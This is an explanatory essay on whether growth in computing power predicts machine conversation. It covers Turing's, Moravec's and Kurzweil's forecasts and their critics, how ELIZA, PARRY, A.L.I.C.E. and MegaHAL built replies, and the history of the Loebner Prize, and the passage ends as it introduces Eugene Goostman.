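# Computing power and machine conversation, from ELIZA to large language models

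## What is claimed when computing power is used to forecast conversation?

Computing power is the number of operations per second that hardware can perform, together with the amount of information it can store. Both have grown enormously since the 1940s, and people have long used that growth to forecast when machines will match human abilities. The best-known early forecast of machine intelligence was about conversation and included a hardware figure. Yet for decades conversation was also the standard counterexample to such forecasts, because chatbots of the 2010s still worked much like ELIZA, a program from 1966, on vastly faster computers. Language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, then produced fluent conversation. Whether the hardware forecasters were right depends a good deal on what they were claiming.

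### Terms and tests

Hardware growth is usually called Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, noticed in the mid-1960s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Crooked Timber's *Singularity review repost* (2012) gives the interval as eighteen months, which compounds to roughly a hundredfold per decade; other accounts give one year or two. The law does not cover what people manage to do with the chips.

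Builders of language models must also consider training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Computing power is the rate at which machines perform such operations. A laboratory can raise the total by buying more chips or running them for longer, so training compute can grow much faster than Moore's law for as long as someone pays for it.

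Open conversation is talk with no fixed topic or goal. In task dialogue, the user has a goal, such as booking a flight, and the program needs a destination, a date and perhaps a seat preference. The designer of a booking program can write down most of what a customer might want, but nobody can do that for open conversation. Any program that converses in ordinary language is a dialogue system, but the word "chatbot" is best kept for those built for open conversation.

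The usual yardstick is the Turing test, a text conversation after which a judge decides who is human. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. He then replaced the man with a machine, creating a three-party test in which the judge compares a human and a machine and decides which is human. Turing also mentioned a two-party form, with one player left out, and noted that examiners already used it to find out whether a student really understood something. Modern researchers use this form too. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, gave each judge a single partner for five minutes.

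Scores from the two forms of the test cannot be compared directly. In a three-party test, the natural measure is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. A perfect imitation should win about half. A test with one partner has no such fixed benchmark because judges sometimes mistake real people for machines, so the machine's score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the human partners' score.

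### Turing's forecast

In 1950, Turing expected that by about 2000 people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) to play the imitation game well. An average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. This is equivalent to a win rate of at least 30 per cent for the machine.

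The storage figure was large for 1950. The Manchester computer Turing worked with held about 165,000 binary digits, so he was asking for about six thousand times as much. He reached the number by a loose comparison with the brain. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end and guessed that most of the capacity went on storing visual impressions, which a player of a typed game could largely do without. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game took more than 10^9, "at any rate against a blind man". For scale, he added that the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica held twice that. He saw no need for faster machines, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

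This was partly a hardware forecast, but Turing considered the problem "mainly one of programming" and expected the engineering to keep up. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that sixty people working at that rate could finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing. Their combined output would be about 10^9 digits, enough to fill the whole store. The storage figure was therefore also an estimate of how much somebody would have to put into the machine. Turing thought writing it all by hand was a poor method, and he proposed building a simpler "child" program and educating it.

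Turing's hardware forecast came true early. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec's figures, supercomputers in 1990 had a billion bytes of memory, eight times what Turing had predicted for ten years later. The conversational ability he predicted did not arrive by his date. Turing had admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view.

### Moravec's hardware argument

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's capacity in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), a unit engineers use for computers. He then extended the trend in hardware to predict when it would reach that capacity.

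He began with the retina because it is well-understood nervous tissue and roboticists had written programs that do something similar. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, each of a million points, and to detect edges and motion at every point. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Multiplying these figures gives a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the same conversion gives 100 million MIPS for the brain.

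Moravec offered chess as a check on the brain estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two figures agree. The check is weak because the only reason to choose a thirtieth is to make them agree. If the brain estimate had been ten times higher or lower, some other efficiency would have fit and sounded just as plausible.

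Moravec based his date on when a computer costing about $1,000 would reach 100 million MIPS, which he expected in the 2020s. A few supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of that target, but nobody was going to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person. The date is sensitive to the assumed pace of improvement. He put the machines available to individual AI programs in 1998 at 500 MIPS, which leaves between 17 and 18 doublings to go. Doubling every year, the rate he saw in the late 1990s, would reach the target in about 2016, while doubling every eighteen months would take until about 2024 and doubling every two years until 2033.

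To connect hardware with ability, Moravec argued that the performance of AI programs keeps pace with the hardware available to researchers. One MIPS was enough to follow a white line in a video image, 10 MIPS to track a complicated grey patch, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Programs that read printed text used hand-made rules at 10 MIPS and began to learn typefaces from examples once machines passed 100 MIPS.

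Moravec used the same claim to explain why AI made little progress between 1960 and 1990, even though computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful. He argued that AI researchers had not shared in the growth. Their field had moved from the largest computers of the 1950s to shared mid-sized ones and then to personal workstations, each cheaper than the last, and a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS to work with throughout. The computing power available to AI programs began to double every year only after 1990.

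Robin Hanson, later known as an economist and forecaster, raised two objections that appeared with Moravec's essay. He first asked whether, if access to hardware drives progress, the typical researcher's machine mattered or the best one anybody had. He also argued that the fields in which progress had tracked hardware (chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting) were ones that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought speed was the bottleneck. Those researchers had chosen fields where they thought the bottleneck was how much a program knows about the world, and where faster machines need not help. Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for supercomputers, and that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous processing and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge".

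That reply concedes quite a lot about conversation, because somebody has to accumulate the knowledge, and the price of a chip does not determine when they will. None of the successes that Moravec listed was a program for open conversation. He pictured human abilities as a landscape being flooded by rising water, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills and "social interaction" among the highest peaks, and he expected the peaks to be submerged by around 2050. He expected cheap hardware in the 2020s, so he allowed about another twenty years for the hardest abilities. People who quote the essay as a forecast of humanlike machines for the 2020s tend to overlook that gap.

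### The case against

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, did the most to popularize this kind of forecast, as part of his case for a "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes explosive. In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran a special report on the idea, much of it hostile. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) treated the singularity as a dramatic story that was simple and wrong. The psychologist Steven Pinker contributed a remark that people still repeat, that sheer processing power is not a "pixie dust" that solves problems by magic. He was talking about the singularity in general and did not say what else conversation would need. His remark is almost useless as a forecast, since it is consistent with good machine conversation arriving in 2023 or never. Gordon Moore himself thought a singularity unlikely, according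 to *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010).

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, and Kurzweil staked $20,000, to go to charity, on Kapor's prediction that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their arguments in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) mostly address different questions. Kapor did not dispute the hardware trend. He argued that people's bodies, senses and emotions shape everything they can think and say, and that a judge who probed for such experience would expose a machine that lacked it. Kurzweil expected a machine to pick up knowledge by reading, but Kapor answered that most human knowledge is tacit and has never been written down, so a program will not find it in books however many it reads.

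Kurzweil split his case into hardware and software. For the hardware, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 operations per second, and expected ordinary silicon to reach that before 2020. His figure is 200 times Moravec's, but if computing power doubles every eighteen months, a factor of 200 adds less than twelve years to the forecast. Exponential trends appeal to forecasters in large part because even an enormous error in the target shifts the date by a tolerable amount. Kurzweil conceded that the software was the harder half. He expected it to come from scanning the brain and copying its methods, after which the machine would educate itself on "all human literature" and the web. Language models did learn from text on that scale, but without the brain scanning he expected to come first.

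The test in the wager is much stricter than Turing's. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview one computer and three humans by text message, spending two hours with each candidate. A single trial therefore involves 24 hours of interviews, and a session has at least three trials. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029.

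The bet appears to be unsettled so far. Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, closes at the end of 2029, and its forecasters have put the chance of a pass at 85 per cent. UC San Diego has announced that recent language models pass as human in conversations of five or fifteen minutes, but two hours with a judge who is trying to expose the machine is a different test.

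Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes mainly about the dangers of advanced AI, criticised forecasts that take some quantity from biology, convert it into computation and estimate when hardware will supply that much. He did so in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a machine with the general abilities of a person.) Moravec's forecast was an early example, and Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy was a recent and far more elaborate one. Yudkowsky argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that the amount one uses is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would date AGI to the year in which engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. Better methods also reduce the computation that a task takes, so the amount required falls while hardware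 improves.

Some of the replies were about whether Yudkowsky had been fair to Moravec. Yudkowsky had said that Moravec predicted strong AI for about 2010. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec gave that date for hardware. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to perform ten trillion operations per second by then, and a $1,000 home computer to match it by 2030. Readers still disagree about how far he also meant the date as a prediction of strong AI.

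The defenders' stronger reply concerned the inputs to AI progress, which are computing power, research labour and time. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few, so they argued that a forecaster should give most attention to computing power. Sceptics answered that methods keep improving even when the number of researchers stays fixed. They also asked whether an ELIZA-style chatbot could compete at any scale with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. The defenders replied that every method has a range within which more computation helps, and that beyond it the returns collapse. New methods mostly extend this range, they said, and the additional computation then produces most of the improvement.

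Chess provides evidence for both sides. Modern software can match the computer champion of 1995 with about 50 times less computation than the champion used, while modern hardware cuts the cost of running the old software by a factor of well over a thousand. By that comparison, hardware mattered far more. If the target is the playing strength of 2015, software looks far more important, because the old program cannot practically reach that strength by running on more hardware. Conversation resembles the 2015 target. If no amount of computation turns ELIZA into GPT-3, there is no sensible way to say what percentage of the difference was due to hardware. The defenders' view also depends on a smooth relation between computation and performance that holds even when the method changes, and it is not obvious why there should be one.

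### Three claims

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that computing power is sufficient for machine conversation, that it is necessary, and that its growth predicts when machines will be able to converse.

Pinker and Kapor were attacking the claim that computing power is sufficient for conversation. Hardly anybody defends it literally, since ELIZA on a modern computer gives the same replies sooner. A version worth testing is that some known method turns extra computation into better conversation. An experiment could test this by holding the method fixed, adding computation over several orders of magnitude and measuring the quality of the conversation. If quality stops improving early, something other than computation is limiting it. The experimenter also has to account for the data, because a larger training run usually takes in more text, and the extra text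 may be causing the improvement. A looser version, closer to Moravec's, is that researchers find the right method soon after the hardware becomes affordable. Testing that version requires measuring the delay between the two.

To say that conversation requires a certain amount of computing power is to say that no method could work with less. Turing made a claim of this sort when he named a storage size, although he thought the programming mattered more. A single program that conversed well after being trained and run on a 1990s desktop computer would refute a strong version of the claim. Without such a program, researchers can shrink the best current method until it no longer converses well. This gives only an upper limit on the power required, because a cleverer method might need less. The computing power used for training also counts. Moravec expected large computers at the factory to train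 programs that modest machines would then run, so a chatbot that runs on a telephone does not prove that fluent conversation requires little computing power.

Yudkowsky criticized the claim that computing power predicts machine conversation, which is partly independent of the claims that it is necessary and that it is sufficient. Computing power might be both necessary and sufficient but useless for forecasting a date if nobody knows the required amount to within a factor of a million, which is thirty years of growth at eighteen months per doubling. Hardware might also predict conversation quite well without being sufficient for it, if money, data and better methods happened to grow alongside it.

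The evidence on prediction has to come from dated forecasts made in advance, including those that failed. Turing's forecast about conversation was wrong, although computers reached the storage capacity he expected sooner than he predicted. Moravec predicted that cheap hardware as powerful as the brain would arrive in the 2020s, the decade in which machines began to talk fluently. This is weak evidence for his approach, because the window was ten years wide, he predicted a date for the hardware rather than for conversation, and anyone looking back in 2026 is likely to remember him better than forecasters who chose other decades.

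## How did chatbots before language models produce their replies?

ELIZA produces its replies by following fixed rules, so it gives the same replies on a fast computer as on a slow one. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote it in the mid-1960s for people typing at terminals that shared one IBM 7094 computer. He printed the rules in full in his paper *ELIZA* (1966), so anyone can work out most of the replies by hand. He hoped readers would stop being impressed by the program once they saw how it worked.

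### ELIZA, step by step

ELIZA needs a script, a list of keywords with rules attached. The script is separate from the program, and by 1966 people had written scripts in Welsh and German. The famous one, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers. Therapists of this school mostly turn patients' statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can act as if he knew almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking.

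In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "My father is afraid of everybody." The program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in its dictionary of keywords. Keywords can have a rank, and if the program finds several, it uses the one with the highest rank. "Everybody" outranks "I", for example, because people who complain that everybody laughed at them usually have somebody particular in mind. Here "my" and "everybody" both have rank 2, so the program uses "my" because it comes first. The program also swaps pronouns as it reads, turning the sentence into "your father is afraid of everybody".

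Each keyword has a list of decomposition patterns, which split a sentence into numbered parts. The first pattern for "my" is (0 YOUR 0 /FAMILY 0). A zero stands for any number of words, including none, and /FAMILY stands for any word that the script labels as a relative. The sentence matches, with "father" as part 4 and "is afraid of everybody" as part 5. If it had not matched, the program would have tried the next pattern, (0 YOUR 0), which matches any sentence containing "your".

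A pattern comes with reassembly rules, which are templates for the reply. This one has four:

1. "Tell me more about your family"
2. "Who else in your family", followed by part 5
3. "Your", followed by part 4
4. "What else comes to mind when you think of your", followed by part 4

ELIZA uses a pattern's reply templates in rotation. Three earlier sentences had matched this pattern, so the program used the fourth template and printed "What else comes to mind when you think of your father". If the user had opened with the same sentence, the reply would have been "Tell me more about your family". The father's fear did not affect either reply. If the user had typed "My sister is allergic to Tuesdays" at the same point, ELIZA would have printed the same question with "sister" in place of "father".

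The user then typed "Bullies", which is not a keyword. For such cases, ELIZA keeps a small store of replies made from earlier sentences. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program makes an extra reply from that sentence and saves it. Much earlier, the user had typed that her boyfriend made her come there. The program now took out the oldest saved reply and asked whether that had "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". "Bicycles" would have led to the same question, even though it can seem like the insight of a therapist who has been listening for a connection. When the program has no saved reply to use, it prints a stock remark such as "Please go on".

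### What later programs added

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist, wrote PARRY in the early 1970s to test a theory of paranoia by simulating a paranoid patient. The program kept numerical levels for fear, anger and mistrust. Threats and insults raised these levels, which affected the replies its rules selected, so the same question could get a civil answer early in an interview and a hostile one later. The levels could reflect that someone had been rude, but they didn't preserve what the person had said. Hutchens (1996), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, adds that PARRY introduced topics of its own, such as a bookmaker who had failed to pay a debt. As with ELIZA, the character also helped make its replies believable, since people expect a paranoid patient to be evasive and change the subject.

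Richard Wallace's A.L.I.C.E., which he began in 1995, returned to ELIZA's method on a larger scale. Wallace's *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.* reports that the program had about 41,000 "categories", each a pattern with a reply attached, compared with about 200 in ELIZA. A pattern can contain a wildcard that stands for any words. A category can also reword an input and send it through the patterns again, so an author who has written a reply to "Who is Socrates?" can direct "Do you know who Socrates is?" to the same reply. Other categories apply only if the program's previous line was a particular one, so a "yes" can get different replies after different questions.

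More than 500 volunteers contributed to A.L.I.C.E. The program logged inputs that matched no specific pattern, and an editor, whom Wallace called the botmaster, wrote replies to them, starting with the most common. This was close to writing by hand, which Turing had thought a poor method.

Jabberwacky, a chatbot by the British programmer Rollo Carpenter, saved what its users typed and reused it, rather than using scripted replies. To answer a new input, it looked for a similar point in an old conversation and repeated what somebody had typed next. Its lines sounded human because humans had written them, but they came from thousands of people with different names, ages and opinions.

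Jason Hutchens, at the University of Western Australia, wrote MegaHAL, a program that built replies from word statistics. It counted which words followed each pair of words in a large body of text. After "the cat", for example, it might find "sat" often and "slept" less often. The program chose a next word in proportion to these counts, then moved along by one word and chose again, which produced text that sounded like English over short stretches. To connect its reply to the conversation, it picked keywords from the user's input and built a sentence outwards from one of them in both directions, using one set of counts for following words and another for preceding words. MegaHAL already used a language model by the usual definition, but the model based each prediction on only two words.

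His other program, HeX, mostly combined techniques that had worked before. Hutchens wrote it in a month, after reading transcripts of earlier contests. It looked first for a hand-written reply to the keywords, then checked for common trick questions, then tried MegaHAL's word chains. It accepted a chain only if it met conditions such as containing at least two keywords. If none of these steps produced a reply, HeX put the user's own words into one of several hundred templates, so that "What is a glooble?" became "I don't know what a glooble is". Hutchens found that word-for-word repetition was the surest sign of a program, so he made sure HeX never used a stored reply twice.

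### Speed and storage

On a computer a million times faster, ELIZA would select the same rule and fill in the same template. The wording of the replies it saves for later depends partly on chance, but speed does not affect that. Speed was not much of a problem in 1966 either. The program looked up each word in a table arranged so that it never had to check more than two entries, and Weizenbaum reported that people sharing the computer need not suffer intolerable delays. A faster machine could run PARRY or A.L.I.C.E. for more users at once, or search a longer list of patterns in the time a user is willing to wait, but somebody would still have to write the patterns.

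MegaHAL is a partial exception, because it made use of extra computing time. In *how megahal works*, Hutchens explains that the program generated hundreds of candidate replies per second, each containing at least one keyword, and displayed the best of them after a short time. A faster computer would have given it more replies to choose from. MegaHAL scored each reply by how surprising its keywords were, using the formula I(w|s) = −log₂ P(w|s), where P(w|s) is the probability of a word w after the preceding text s, according to the program's counts. A word with a probability of one in eight scores 3 bits, and one with a probability of one in 1,024 scores 10. Hutchens wanted original replies, and this rule favours them. But it doesn't measure whether a reply makes sense, so generating a thousand times as many candidates would give the user a more surprising reply that was quite possibly worse.

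A.L.I.C.E. improved on ELIZA largely by having more patterns, but storing a reply to every possible input soon takes too much storage. Suppose that a program does this for inputs up to a certain length. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are 20,000^10, or about 10^43, strings of ten words, and every additional word multiplies the number by 20,000. If storage grows a million times, as it might in thirty years, the program can cover inputs that are log(1,000,000) / log(20,000), or about 1.4, words longer. A program that began with a reply to every three-word input would then have a reply to every four-word input and to a fraction of one per cent of five-word inputs.

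Most of these strings are gibberish, so the calculation overstates the storage needed. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, an average of about 32 choices for each word instead of 20,000. At that rate, a million times more storage makes room for four more words. But people do not talk in single sentences, and the number of possible conversations multiplies with each added sentence.

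Miller's estimate appears in a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block about a machine that relies entirely on stored conversations. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which at least one side's contributions are sensible. The machine stores the whole list. When a judge types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the second line. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. If the list is complete, the machine passes an hour-long Turing test whatever the judge types, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster".

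Block argued against the idea that intelligence consists in a capacity to respond sensibly. He concluded that how a system produces its responses also matters. His argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, not that anyone could build it. Block supposed that 10^15 of Miller's sentences are meaningful and that an hour's test contains about 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Storing a single reply to each thing the judge might type would still leave around 10^750, because only the judge's fifty or so sentences would need separate branches.

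Block also pointed out that the machine performs much better than it needs to. Real people misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a program that only had to match them might manage with a fairly small number of stored conversations and some tricks like Weizenbaum's. He thought such shortcuts could only postpone the explosion in the number of conversations to be stored, but he left open whether they might postpone it for long enough.

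### The case for a modest set of patterns

A.L.I.C.E. is roughly the hybrid that Block had in mind. Wallace argued that it should work however many sentences are possible, because people type a few things very often and most things hardly ever. He found that inputs to A.L.I.C.E. roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common item appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Writing replies to the most common inputs first therefore covers a lot of conversation quickly.

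A short list of prepared replies can cover a large share of what people type, but extending that coverage takes many more entries. As an illustration, if people typed ten million different things and the frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, the 200 most common inputs would account for about 35 per cent of everything typed, and the 41,000 most common for about 67 per cent. Wildcards would raise both figures, since one pattern can cover many inputs. But each further doubling of the list would add only about four percentage points, and covering 90 per cent would take nearly two million entries. Storing that many short replies is cheap, but finding people to write them is hard.

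Wallace's case depended equally on his claim that most casual conversation is "stateless", meaning that a suitable reply depends only on what the other person has just typed. As a teenager with no interest in sport, he had got by with all-purpose answers such as "No, who won?", which worked for any question about whether he had seen last night's game. Occasionally the program has to remember one more line. If it has just asked "What game?" and the user types "Basketball", it can answer "Sorry I missed it". Wallace accepted that conversation in courtrooms and classrooms is different, but thought that people at parties rarely draw on more of the conversation than this.

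People can sometimes keep a conversation going by nodding along or giving vague answers, but only if the other person cooperates. Someone making small talk with a stranger about last night's game will accept a vague answer and move on, while someone who is curious about the answer, or suspicious of it, will ask another question.

### Follow-ups, memory and rare inputs

A chatbot may recognise a common input and still be unable to answer it. "Why?" is probably one of the most common things people type to a chatbot, and one pattern matches every instance, but the right answer depends entirely on what came before. If A.L.I.C.E. needed a separate reply for every combination of one previous input and one current input, its 41,000 patterns would become about 1.7 billion pairs, nearly all of them too rare for an editor to notice. The uneven frequency of inputs therefore helps much less with sequences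 than with single inputs.

In the transcripts Hutchens collected from a 1995 contest, Robby Garner's program FRED, which matched inputs to phrases it had encountered before, claimed that the band Nine Inch Nails had appeared in *Star Trek*. When the judge asked which series, it replied, "No, he was a pirate." Thomas Whalen's entry played a night cleaner accused of stealing a radio, and it did well while the judge asked about the theft. It also insulted the judge, but when asked about the insult, it printed "Huh?" because it had nothing stored about its own remark.

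The programs were no better at remembering earlier turns. Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist asked a judge about children, and the judge typed "I don't have any children." When the judge then asked about the weather, the program asked whether, to the best of the judge's knowledge, the judge had children. It could reuse a topic from the conversation, much as ELIZA had with the boyfriend, but it did not use the judge's answer.

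Chatbots handled two kinds of rare input badly. Some inputs used a familiar word in an unfamiliar way. When a judge asked who Muddy Waters was, meaning the blues singer, PC Therapist replied with a joke about living longer by drinking only water. Others were ordinary questions worded in ways the author had not foreseen. Whalen's cleaner could not answer when the judge asked where it did its cleaning or whose office it cleaned, but it named the building when asked "where do you work?" Judges trying to expose the machine also typed things that nobody would normally type to a stranger, so more of their inputs were the rare ones that Wallace's method leaves until last.

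Occasional bad replies also add up over a conversation. If a program had a good reply to 95 per cent of inputs, and its failures were independent of one another, it would get through twenty inputs without a bad reply only a little over a third of the time. A casual user may forgive one odd reply, but a judge can ask about it, and follow-up questions were what these programs handled worst.

Weizenbaum had identified much of this in 1966. ELIZA discarded everything the user typed apart from the few replies it saved, and he thought the test of understanding was whether a program could draw valid conclusions from what someone had told it. His example was a man who says he is not married and later mentions his wife. A better program, he suggested, would tentatively infer that the man was widowed or divorced, while allowing that he might be confused. Storing both remarks would have been easy even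 then, but the program would also need a way to work out that they conflict. It could not rely on a pattern for that pair of sentences, because hardly any author would have thought to write one.

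## Did chatbots improve while computers became millions of times faster?

Weizenbaum's computer, the IBM 7094, could do 250,000 additions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM 7094 Computer*. It cost at least $3 million and had about 150 kilobytes of memory. A server of the mid-2010s might have had twenty processor cores, each running at 2.5 billion cycles a second and adding eight numbers per cycle. At full capacity, it could do 400 billion additions a second, 1.6 million times the 7094's rate. If the server cost $10,000, a dollar bought roughly 500 million times as many additions per second as it had in the 1960s, not adjusting for inflation.

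Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, estimated that computer power grew by an average of 55 per cent a year between 1940 and 2001. At that rate, it would have grown about 4.6 million-fold from 1966 to 2001. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation then kept falling at its long-run rate until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed.

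These figures are all approximate. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset*, a copy of Nordhaus's data on individual machines, carries a warning that the data seem to differ from other sources by orders of magnitude. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* puts the total gain since people calculated by hand at a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard of comparison. A comparison circulated as Slashdot's *a quadrillion mainframes on your lap* put the gain from the IBM 7090, the 7094's predecessor, to a 2021 laptop at a factor of a quadrillion, but it counted the 7090's slow magnetic tape as well as its slow arithmetic. "Millions of times" is a cautious description, and a larger number would only increase the contrast with progress in conversation.

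Lane, Hay and colleagues (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025) found an original printout of ELIZA in Weizenbaum's archives at MIT and got it running on a restored copy of the 1960s operating system, inside software that imitates the 7094. Anyone with a Unix-like computer can run all of it, but ELIZA converses no better there than it did on the original three-million-dollar machine.

### The first Loebner contest

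The longest record of chatbot conversation comes from the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test that ran from 1991 to 2019. Shieber refereed the first contest, at the Computer Museum in Boston, and described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

The organisers knew that no program could pass an open test, so they restricted the conversations. Each program's author chose a topic, and the judges had to keep to it and converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". The ten judges had answered a newspaper advertisement, and none had special expertise in computing. They talked to six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. The organisers had planned to use four people and allow fifteen minutes per conversation, but some rented computers failed and the press had deadlines. Each judge then ranked the eight from least to most human and marked where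 they thought the machines ended and the people began.

On average, the judges placed both people above all six programs, but individual judges made mistakes. They took a program for a person in eight of 60 verdicts, five of them on the winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist. They took a person for a computer at about the same rate, in three of 20 verdicts. All three were on Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, and at least one of those judges thought that no human would know so much.

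PC Therapist's official topic was "whimsical conversation". Shieber pointed out that this is a style rather than a topic, and that it makes nonsense look deliberate. Much of the program's output was the judge's own words with the pronouns swapped. When a judge complained that it was trying to make things difficult and added "aren't you?", it repeated the complaint with "aren't i?" on the end. Computer experts could easily spot this, but the judges were not experts, and the rules kept them from probing. The judges knew ELIZA a little from their selection interviews, and more than one said the contest programs were disappointing by comparison. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, then asking the same question several times, but the rules prohibited both.

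Shieber argued that the restrictions had ruined the test without making it easier to build a program that could pass legitimately. Even when the topic is limited to Washington, DC, a judge may reasonably ask whether the city's zoo has many marmosets, and a program that can handle every reasonable question about Washington can handle practically anything. He compared limiting the topic to asking an early calculating machine to multiply only even numbers.

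Shieber's other main objection was about timing. He thought a technology prize works when the goal is just beyond what people can already do. The Kremer prize for human-powered flight, announced in 1959, met that condition, and a team won it in 1977. Shieber imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight set up in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's day. Somebody wins the first year with springs on his shoes. With only a year until the next contest, everybody else builds bigger springs, and after 25 years the chairman announces that human-powered flight has made little progress. Meanwhile, people studying anatomy and bird flight have learned things that will eventually matter, but that don't help anyone jump high enough to win the contest.

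The psychologist Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, had announced almost exactly that, telling the audience that "little progress has been made in the last twenty-five years", meaning since ELIZA. Shieber replied that research on language had advanced in ways no contest entry would show. The two claims are compatible, because Epstein was right about the programs in front of him and Shieber was talking about work that had not yet produced a program that could converse. In 1992 the number of programs fell to three, and PC Therapist won again, this time on the topic of men and women.

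### Later contests

Much of the AI establishment then turned against the prize. In 2003, Salon's *Artificial stupidity* reported that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and his organising committee had resigned after Loebner refused to change the contest along the lines Shieber had suggested. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, called the prize "obnoxious and stupid" and offered money to anyone who could persuade Loebner to abolish it. Those who kept entering were largely self-taught programmers and hobbyists.

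The organisers removed the limit on topics in 1995 and kept changing the format. Judges had five minutes with each partner in 2003, more than twenty minutes per pair in the next few years, five again in 2008 and 2009, and twenty-five from 2010. The last contest, in 2019, had no human contestants. Members of the public chatted with seventeen programs, knowing they were programs, and voted for the ones they liked.

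Taken at face value, the contest results from 1991 to 2009 show chatbots getting steadily worse. PC Therapist convinced five of ten judges in 1991. *Mind vs. Machine* (Christian, 2011) reports that in 2008 the twelve judges picked a program over a person five times, and that three of those votes went to Elbot, a chatbot from the company Artificial Solutions. One more vote would have given Elbot a third of the judges, putting it above Turing's 30 per cent. In 2009 no program won a vote.

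A more likely explanation is that the tests were different and the human opponents varied. Between 2008 and 2009, the people changed at least as much as the programs. In 2008, some of the people answered guardedly. When a judge asked one of them whether there were too many cars on the road, the person replied, "it's not for me to say". The program in the same pair opened with jokes, and the judge relaxed and treated it as the person. Christian, a writer who competed against the programs as one of the humans in 2009, spent months preparing and deliberately talked too much. The contest software transmitted every keystroke as it happened. In five minutes with one judge, he typed 1,089 characters, while Cleverbot, the successor to Jabberwacky, typed 356. The typing switched between him and the judge 492 times, compared with 33 for Cleverbot.

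The list of winners isn't much help in measuring progress either. The annual award went to the best program entered that year, however good or bad it was. PC Therapist won four of the first five contests, and Steve Worswick's Mitsuku won five times between 2013 and 2019, but a repeat winner could have improved a lot or hardly at all.

Loebner also promised $25,000 for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation, and $100,000 for one that could handle pictures and sound as well. Nobody won either prize. Elbot came unusually close to Turing's mark but failed to convince three quarters of the judges. Salon found the criteria for the $100,000 prize rather vague. The contest ended a few years before language models might have had a serious chance at the $25,000.

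### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 Kevin Warwick, then at the University of Reading, announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first machine to pass the Turing test. He had organised a contest at the Royal Society in London with thirty judges and five programs. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a program and a hidden person at the same time. A third of the judges decided that Goostman was human, just over the 30 per cent that Turing had forecast. At a similar event two years earlier, Goostman had convinced 29 per cent of the judges.

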